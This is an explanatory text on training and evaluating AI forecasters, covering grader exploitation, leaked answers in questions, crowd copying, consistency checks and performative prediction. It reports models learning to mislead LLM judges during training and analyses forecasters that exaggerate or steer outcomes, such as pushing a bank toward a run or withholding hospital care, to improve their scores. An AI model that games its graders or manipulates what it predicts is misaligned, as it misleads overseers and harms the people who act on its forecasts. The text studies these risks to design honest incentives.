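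Stronger judges are harder to exploit. *RLSR* (2025) also found that models in training quickly learned to manipulate small judges but not GPT-4o. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models against judges that reason before scoring. These models learned a style of response that also misled a stronger judge and, on a public benchmark, GPT-4.1. Checking with a second judge can therefore miss the problem, so it makes sense for a person to read some of the highest-scoring answers.

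A trick may be easy to stop once someone has identified it. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

### Clues in the questions

A question can itself reveal what the grader recorded, in which case a model may not need to exploit the grader. For example, as mentioned above, if a backtest uses only resolved questions, any question whose deadline hasn't passed must have resolved early.

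Questions written from news reports contain a less obvious clue to their answers, because news tends to report what happened and rarely mentions what didn't. Suppose each of many events has a 2% chance of happening, and a question writer writes a question about every event that happens but only one in a hundred of those that don't. The odds of Yes among the resulting questions are 0.02 to 0.0098, so a forecaster who knows how the writer chooses questions should report 67%.

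Paleka and colleagues found many questions of this kind in a dataset that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from daily news. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they admit the judgment is subjective. The bias can also remove questions. A company that closes early in 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so a question writer working from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue later that year. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about it, though.

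To measure how much such clues reveal about the answers, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer forecasting questions from the wording alone, without news articles. They tested it on later questions than those used in training.

| Questions | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' news questions, four options | up to 80% | 25% |
| Same method with a newer question writer, four options | 55% | 25% |
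| Manifold | 59% | 50% |
| Metaculus | 55% | 50% |

(These figures come from the appendix, but the main text gives over 80% for yes-or-no questions from the first dataset.) Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, because the wording shows what kind of event a question concerns, and some kinds happen more often than others. That might explain the results on Manifold and Metaculus, but it seems unlikely to explain 80% accuracy with four options.

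A model trained on questions that give away their answers can learn to use the clues instead of forecasting. The developers of OpenForecaster generated questions from news articles, and more than 40% of those they selected contained the answer outright, even though their prompts had told the question writer to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. After they removed the leaked answers, training on 30,000 questions improved it, and with all their filters applied they got better results from only 10,000.

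Training can also leak outcomes from one question to another. A model that has just been rewarded for naming the winner of an election can use that knowledge on a later question about that election's primaries. Paleka and colleagues point out that sorting the questions by date prevents this but mainly teaches the model to make short-range forecasts. The effect of this leakage may be small in practice, since the OpenForecaster team noticed no real difference between training in date order and in random order.

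An audit can show that a leak is too small to matter. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) checked whether the news summaries supplied to the models revealed market prices, and found eight that did, or 0.8%. Four of these were in the main comparison of 512 questions. A model could lose at most 5 points on each question, so the four could have changed the average difference between two models by at most 0.04. The reported differences were between 0.2 and 0.3.

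### Copying the crowd

ForecastBench in effect made the crowd the grader when it scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening but expects the crowd's forecast to be 10% on the day of scoring. Reporting 10% would get a perfect score, while honestly reporting 30% would incur a penalty of 0.04, even if 30% is the more accurate estimate.

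Copying the crowd's forecast also works well against real outcomes, because crowds are good forecasters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the crowd's figure the most powerful single input for ForecastBench's market questions. Even if a benchmark withholds that figure, a model may find it through a search or remember it from training. For example, people on the forecasting site Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning. A model that has read that discussion may "match human performance" only by repeating what people said.

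Paleka and colleagues propose showing every model the crowd's forecast and scoring the model's improvement over it, measured as the crowd's Brier loss minus the model's. If the crowd's forecast is m and the model, after taking it into account, believes p, an honest report earns (p − m)² on average, while copying the crowd earns 0. If the model believes 30% and the crowd's forecast is 10%, an honest report earns 0.04 on average, the same amount it lost when models were graded against the crowd's forecast.

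The main difficulty is detecting small improvements. If the crowd says 25% and the true probability is 30%, a perfect forecaster gains only 0.0025 per question on average, while luck typically moves the result by about 0.046. The gain would reach twice its standard error only after around 1,300 independent questions. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't correct for a faulty grader either, since a forecaster who predicts the grader's mistakes will also beat the crowd.

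*AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses another method to measure what a model adds. It finds the weighted average of the market price and the model's forecast that best predicts the outcomes. On a set of heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the model, but the best average gave the model about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. A model that only copied the price could not have improved the average. On ForecastBench, the model did better than the market, and adding the price didn't help.

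### Better grading

Auditing a random sample of outcomes is the most direct way to estimate a grader's error rate. The expert who checked outcomes for Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking 100 questions would take about 22 hours and checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours. But a sample of 100 can easily miss rare mistakes. If a grader makes a particular mistake on 1% of questions, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no example of it. Auditors who suspect exploitation should also check questions where a model did surprisingly well, but they can't use those questions to estimate the overall error rate.

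Combining several graders adds little accuracy when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three language models the same search results for 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Three graders with 82% accuracy and independent mistakes would reach 91% by majority vote, but these models tended to fail on the same questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. Letting them debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, because confident models that were wrong persuaded models that had been right. The models were cheap, so current graders should do better, but voting still can't correct the mistakes they all make.

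Agreement is more useful for deciding which questions need a person. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests accepting those outcomes automatically and sending the rest to people. A benchmark that dropped the rest to save money would be selecting questions again. An event that happens will often leave clear reports, while one that doesn't may leave none, so the remaining questions could resolve Yes more often than the full set would.

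### Checking forecasts against each other

Consistency checks test whether a model's forecasts obey the laws of probability, which requires no grader. The chances that a bill will pass and that it won't should add up to 100%, and the chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. If forecasts break these rules, someone could place a set of bets against them that is sure to make money. Since no one has to wait for an outcome, the checks also work for questions about the distant future. OpenForecaster's developers used them on yes-or-no questions reaching as far as 2028. Training improved the model's consistency by 44% on a measure based on such bets and by 19% on a statistical one.

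The checks can also reveal some ways a model adjusts to a grader. Suppose a grader wrongly records Yes for 5% of events that don't happen and makes no other mistakes. A model that has learned to predict the grader's records will give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 105%. If the grader also records No for 5% of events that do happen, the two probabilities add up to 100% and the model passes. The adjustment would still show up on a question with three possible winners, where the model's probabilities would add up to 105%.

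A model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong, for instance by wrongly assuming that one candidate will win an election and working out all the consequences correctly. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. If consistency were the only training reward, training would not push the model to use evidence about the world, because any coherent set of forecasts would get the maximum reward.

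## Forecasts that change what they predict

Even with a perfect grader, an honest forecast may not get the best score if the forecast changes the event. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, the forecast is self-defeating, because drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier. A video site's prediction that a visitor will like a video is self-fulfilling when the site displays the video prominently, since the visitor then becomes more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give these as examples of performativity, the influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts.

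The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting is impossible because forecasts change what they predict. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If f(r) is the event's probability after the forecaster publishes the report r, then r is self-consistent, or a fixed point, when f(r) = r. If f has no jumps, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere between 0 and 1, so at least one self-consistent forecast exists. There may be several, with very different scores.

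### Why more predictable events score better

Even a forecaster who reports an event's true probability p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p). A forecaster whose reports influence p can reduce that loss by pushing p toward 0 or 1.

Suppose lenders read a forecast of the probability that a company will go bankrupt. If the forecast is 50%, they wait, and the risk is 50%. If it is 95%, they withdraw their money, and the risk is 95%. Each forecast matches the risk that results from it, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first and 0.0475 for the second. The Brier score therefore favors the forecast that makes bankruptcy more likely, regardless of which outcome people want.

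The best-scoring report may not be self-consistent. Suppose donors give more to a candidate who seems likely to win, so that a report of r makes the candidate's chance of winning 0.6 + 0.3r. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%.

| Report | Chance after the report | Unavoidable loss | Penalty for misreporting | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 0.172 | 0.032 | 0.204 |
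| 86% | 86% | 0.122 | 0 | 0.122 |
| 95% | 88.5% | 0.102 | 0.004 | 0.106 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

Reporting 100% gives the best expected score, although the candidate then has only a 90% chance of winning. The exaggeration adds 0.010 to the loss through inaccuracy but lowers the unavoidable loss by 0.032.

A self-defeating forecast can reverse the incentive. Suppose that forecasting an accident with probability r makes its actual probability 0.9 − 0.2r. The self-consistent forecast is 75%, but the report with the best expected score is about 71%, because a weaker warning makes the accident slightly more likely and so more predictable.

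### How far the best report can be from an honest one

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response f that makes that forecast the only self-consistent one, even though another report scores better. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that a best-scoring report between 0 and 1 is self-consistent is zero.

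The reason is that the penalty for misreporting is flat around the honest report, while the unavoidable loss usually has a slope there. A tiny exaggeration therefore adds almost no penalty but reduces the unavoidable loss. The slope is zero only by coincidence, such as when the self-consistent forecast is exactly 50% under the Brier score.

The size of the distortion depends on how strongly the forecast moves the event. Suppose that changing the report by one percentage point changes the event's probability by at most L points. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, their bounds then imply that

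- the best report is within L/2 of the probability it produces;
- if L is below 1, the best report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the self-consistent forecast, of which there is only one.

In the election example L is 0.3, so the limits are 15 and 21 points. The actual gaps are 10 and 14. If L is 0.01, the first limit is half a point, so the distortion is negligible for forecasts that few people act on. The log score has a smaller limit, about 0.22L, and with it the best report in the election example is 93% instead of 100%.

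When L is 1 or more, both problems can occur together. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. After a report r, the probability of a run is

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. The first leaves the bank fairly safe and has an expected Brier loss of 0.09. But the report with the lowest loss, 0.054, is 100%, and after it the bank has a 95% chance of a run.

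Oesterheld and colleagues also computed best reports for questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses. The distance between the report and the distribution it produced averaged 0.10, the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The report's average distance from the self-consistent forecast was 0.15. These calculations describe a perfect score maximizer in an invented world, so they don't show how often trained models behave this way.

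### Scoring rules that narrow the gap

For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the gap between the best report and the probability it produces as small as desired. As the first section explained, every proper rule corresponds to a convex curve of honest expected scores. The gap is at most L times the curve's slope divided by the rate at which that slope changes. For the exponential curve e^(Kr), the slope divided by its rate of change is 1/K everywhere, so the gap is at most L/K, and a large K keeps reports almost honest. With K = 30, the best report in the election example falls from 100% to 87%, and the candidate's chance is then 86%.

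However, the penalty for misreporting becomes very uneven. With K = 30, the penalty for the same misreport is about 150 times as large when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%, and over three million times as large at 75% as at 25%. A model trained with this rule would have almost no incentive to get low probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a tight guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks.

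Under the exponential rule, the forecaster also always prefers the highest self-consistent forecast, so it would still favor the bank run. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, and some error roughly proportional to L always remains possible.

### A fixed payment and an audit

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers a forecaster who may be penalized for misreporting after an audit. Let p be the event's probability before anyone publishes a forecast. In Chan's drift model, a report r moves the probability to αr + (1 − α)p. The election example fits this model, with p = 0.86 and α = 0.3.

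Adding an audit to a strictly proper rule moves the best report closer to the honest one but never makes them equal, because the expected audit penalty is also flat around the honest report. In the election example, with the Brier score and an expected penalty of 5(r − p)², the best report is 87.7%. With a penalty ten times as large, it is 85.9%, still slightly above the honest 85.7%.

Chan solves this by replacing the scoring rule with a fixed payment minus the audit penalty. The payment then doesn't depend on whether the event happens, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the event, and the best report is p.

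This assumes that the expected penalty rises with the distance between the report and p. An auditor who could measure that distance would have little need for the forecast. If the auditor instead judges the report by the outcome, the forecaster again has an incentive to influence the event. Chan suggests that users could subpoena a financial institution's documents, but says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer can subtract a penalty from a model's reward, but needs p to calculate it.

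The rule also rewards a forecast of what would have happened without the forecast, which may not be what people need. In Chan's second model, confident forecasts push the event's probability toward 50%, as when a favorite's supporters stay home. If the probability would be 90% without a forecast, the rule rewards reporting 90%, but publishing that number lowers the probability to 64%.

### Removing the unavoidable loss

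Since the trouble comes from p(1 − p), another approach is to estimate that term and subtract it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how to do this when the same forecast applies to several independent cases. If the event happens in a fraction q of n cases, the corrected Brier loss is

(q − r)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1).

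The score's average is exactly (f(r) − r)², the penalty for misreporting alone. In the election example, that average would be 0 for a report of 86% and 0.01 for a report of 100%. This holds with as few as two cases, though the score would then be very noisy. The method suits a forecast for many similar patients or loans but can't score a forecast of a single election.

The two bankruptcy forecasts, 50% and 95%, would now get the same score, so the scoring rule no longer favors ruining the company, though it doesn't favor saving it either. The guarantee also requires that a self-consistent forecast exists, and sometimes none does.

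### A hospital with no self-consistent forecast

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so any forecast up to 70% leads to a 90% risk and any higher forecast leads to a 20% risk. A forecast of exactly 70% minimizes the expected Brier loss, at 0.13. Patients then get no extra care, and 90% of them die. The corrected score of Boeken and colleagues also favors 70%, because no other forecast is as close to the risk it produces.

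Calibration is still possible if the forecaster randomizes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn nearly calibrated forecasts however people respond to them, even when a small change in the forecast abruptly changes the response. In the hospital, a forecaster could randomly assign a forecast of 70% to five-sevenths of the patients and 70.1% to the rest. Overall, 70% would die, so a check that groups these nearly identical forecasts would show no error. But only the 29% of patients with the higher forecast would get the extra care, although every patient needs it. Perdomo also proves that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have the worst possible squared error, because its self-consistent forecast may leave the event as uncertain as possible.

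It is better to ask for the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. These risks, 20% and 90%, don't depend on the forecast if the forecast affects the patient only through the hospital's decision. But the hospital sees only the outcome of the option it chooses, so it can score only the forecast for that option. An honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.16 if the hospital gives extra care and 0.09 if it doesn't. The forecaster can therefore lower its expected loss by claiming that the risk with extra care is 95%, so that the hospital withholds it. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

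One way around the theorem is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to weight rare choices more heavily in the score, but the hospital would then have to deliberately withhold care from some patients. Another way is to reward the forecaster for good outcomes. Boeken and colleagues show that a reward for survival plus a small bonus for accuracy leads to the right decision and an honest forecast for the chosen option. The bonus must be too small to outweigh the difference between the options, and the hospital must be able to express its goals as a formula, which is easy for survival but hard for most decisions.

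### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's method needs no such formula. Two or more forecasters each estimate the risk with and without extra care. The hospital accepts the most favorable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. Each forecaster's score is its proper score for the chosen option minus the average score of the others.

Suppose both forecasters claim that extra care carries a 95% risk. The hospital withholds it, and both score 0. If one switches to its honest estimate of 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.16 against its rival's 0.72, so it gains 0.56 by telling the truth. If both are honest, each scores 0 on average whichever option the hospital chooses, so neither benefits from steering the hospital toward the more predictable option.

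Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and all the forecasters are honest about it. They also have no reason to lie about the other options, but not always a reason to be honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only scores of this zero-sum form can achieve this. The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- All the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knew more than its rival about a particular option, it would expect to win when the hospital chose that option, and so would have a reason to steer.
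- Each forecaster treats the others' reports as given and looks for its own best reply. Two copies of a model that always answer identically would score 0 even if both were lying.
- The decision maker sticks to the rule when forecasts conflict, which can mean ignoring half of them.
- The options are specific enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants but not dishes, so the forecast for a restaurant can still influence which dish the diner orders there.

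Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training let the networks learn directly from how their forecasts affected the decision. With ordinary scoring, their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but their accuracy over all actions soon fell sharply and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decisions kept getting better. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. The two forecasters were copies or slight variations of the same network, so the tests provide little evidence about rivals with very different information.

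### Training without credit for influence

Whether a model learns to exploit its influence depends on how its developers use the outcomes. If they retrain it to match what happened after its last forecasts, each update treats those outcomes as fixed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this learning, as opposed to steering, which lowers the loss by changing the data. In the election example, retraining moves a first report of 60% to 78%, then 83%, 85% and finally 86%, the self-consistent forecast. Retraining in the bank example also ends at a self-consistent forecast, but the starting point determines which one. A first report of 50% leads to 10%, while one of 70% leads to 90%.

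Training for the GRPO forecasters in earlier sections scored all the replies in a group against the same recorded outcome, so no reply could improve its score by changing that outcome. If a developer instead published each forecast and rewarded it according to the outcome that followed, the updates would favor forecasts that make events predictable, even if the model never reasoned about its influence. Selecting the model version with the best record on published forecasts could have the same effect. Hudson adds that a model might itself search for the forecast that would score best, or carry over habits learned from historical data to a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the concern to an AI that maximizes its long-term accuracy, which might try to make the world more predictable.

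In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design that excludes such rewards. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward or select it for what happens after people see its forecasts. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training losses, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. The researchers argue that both numbers are small but haven't measured them for a real system.

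When several forecasts are self-consistent, their design leaves the choice among them to separate software with explicit criteria that people can audit. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on any part of it. The system reports the smallest such set, which Heitzig proves always exists. In simple cases, it is a range from the probability with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated forecasting would reach. If the candidate in the election example has a 60% chance without a published forecast, the answer would be "60% to 86%". A range is less useful than a single number. Proper scoring rules are also hard to extend to sets, so the system would have to derive the range from a model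 trained to give ordinary probabilities.

### From theorems to deployed forecasters

The theorems establish what a forecaster would gain by exploiting its influence, usually assuming that it knows how people will respond. The simulations show that small networks can learn to exploit their influence when training directly rewards it. Oesterheld and colleagues, Chan, Boeken and colleagues, and Hudson do not report observing this in a deployed AI forecaster. Real forecasts do influence events, as with traffic and recommended videos, but that alone doesn't show that a forecaster has learned to exploit its influence.

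An operator could look for evidence by publishing a random half of a system's forecasts, withholding the rest, and comparing how often the events happen in each half. The difference would show how much publication affects the events. If published forecasts of 100% came true only 90% of the time while withheld ones were accurate, that would suggest the kind of exaggeration in the election example. Calibration checks would not catch a forecaster that chose 95% over 50% in the bankruptcy example, because both forecasts come true as often as they should. To catch it, the operator would need to know how lenders would have responded to a forecast of 50%.
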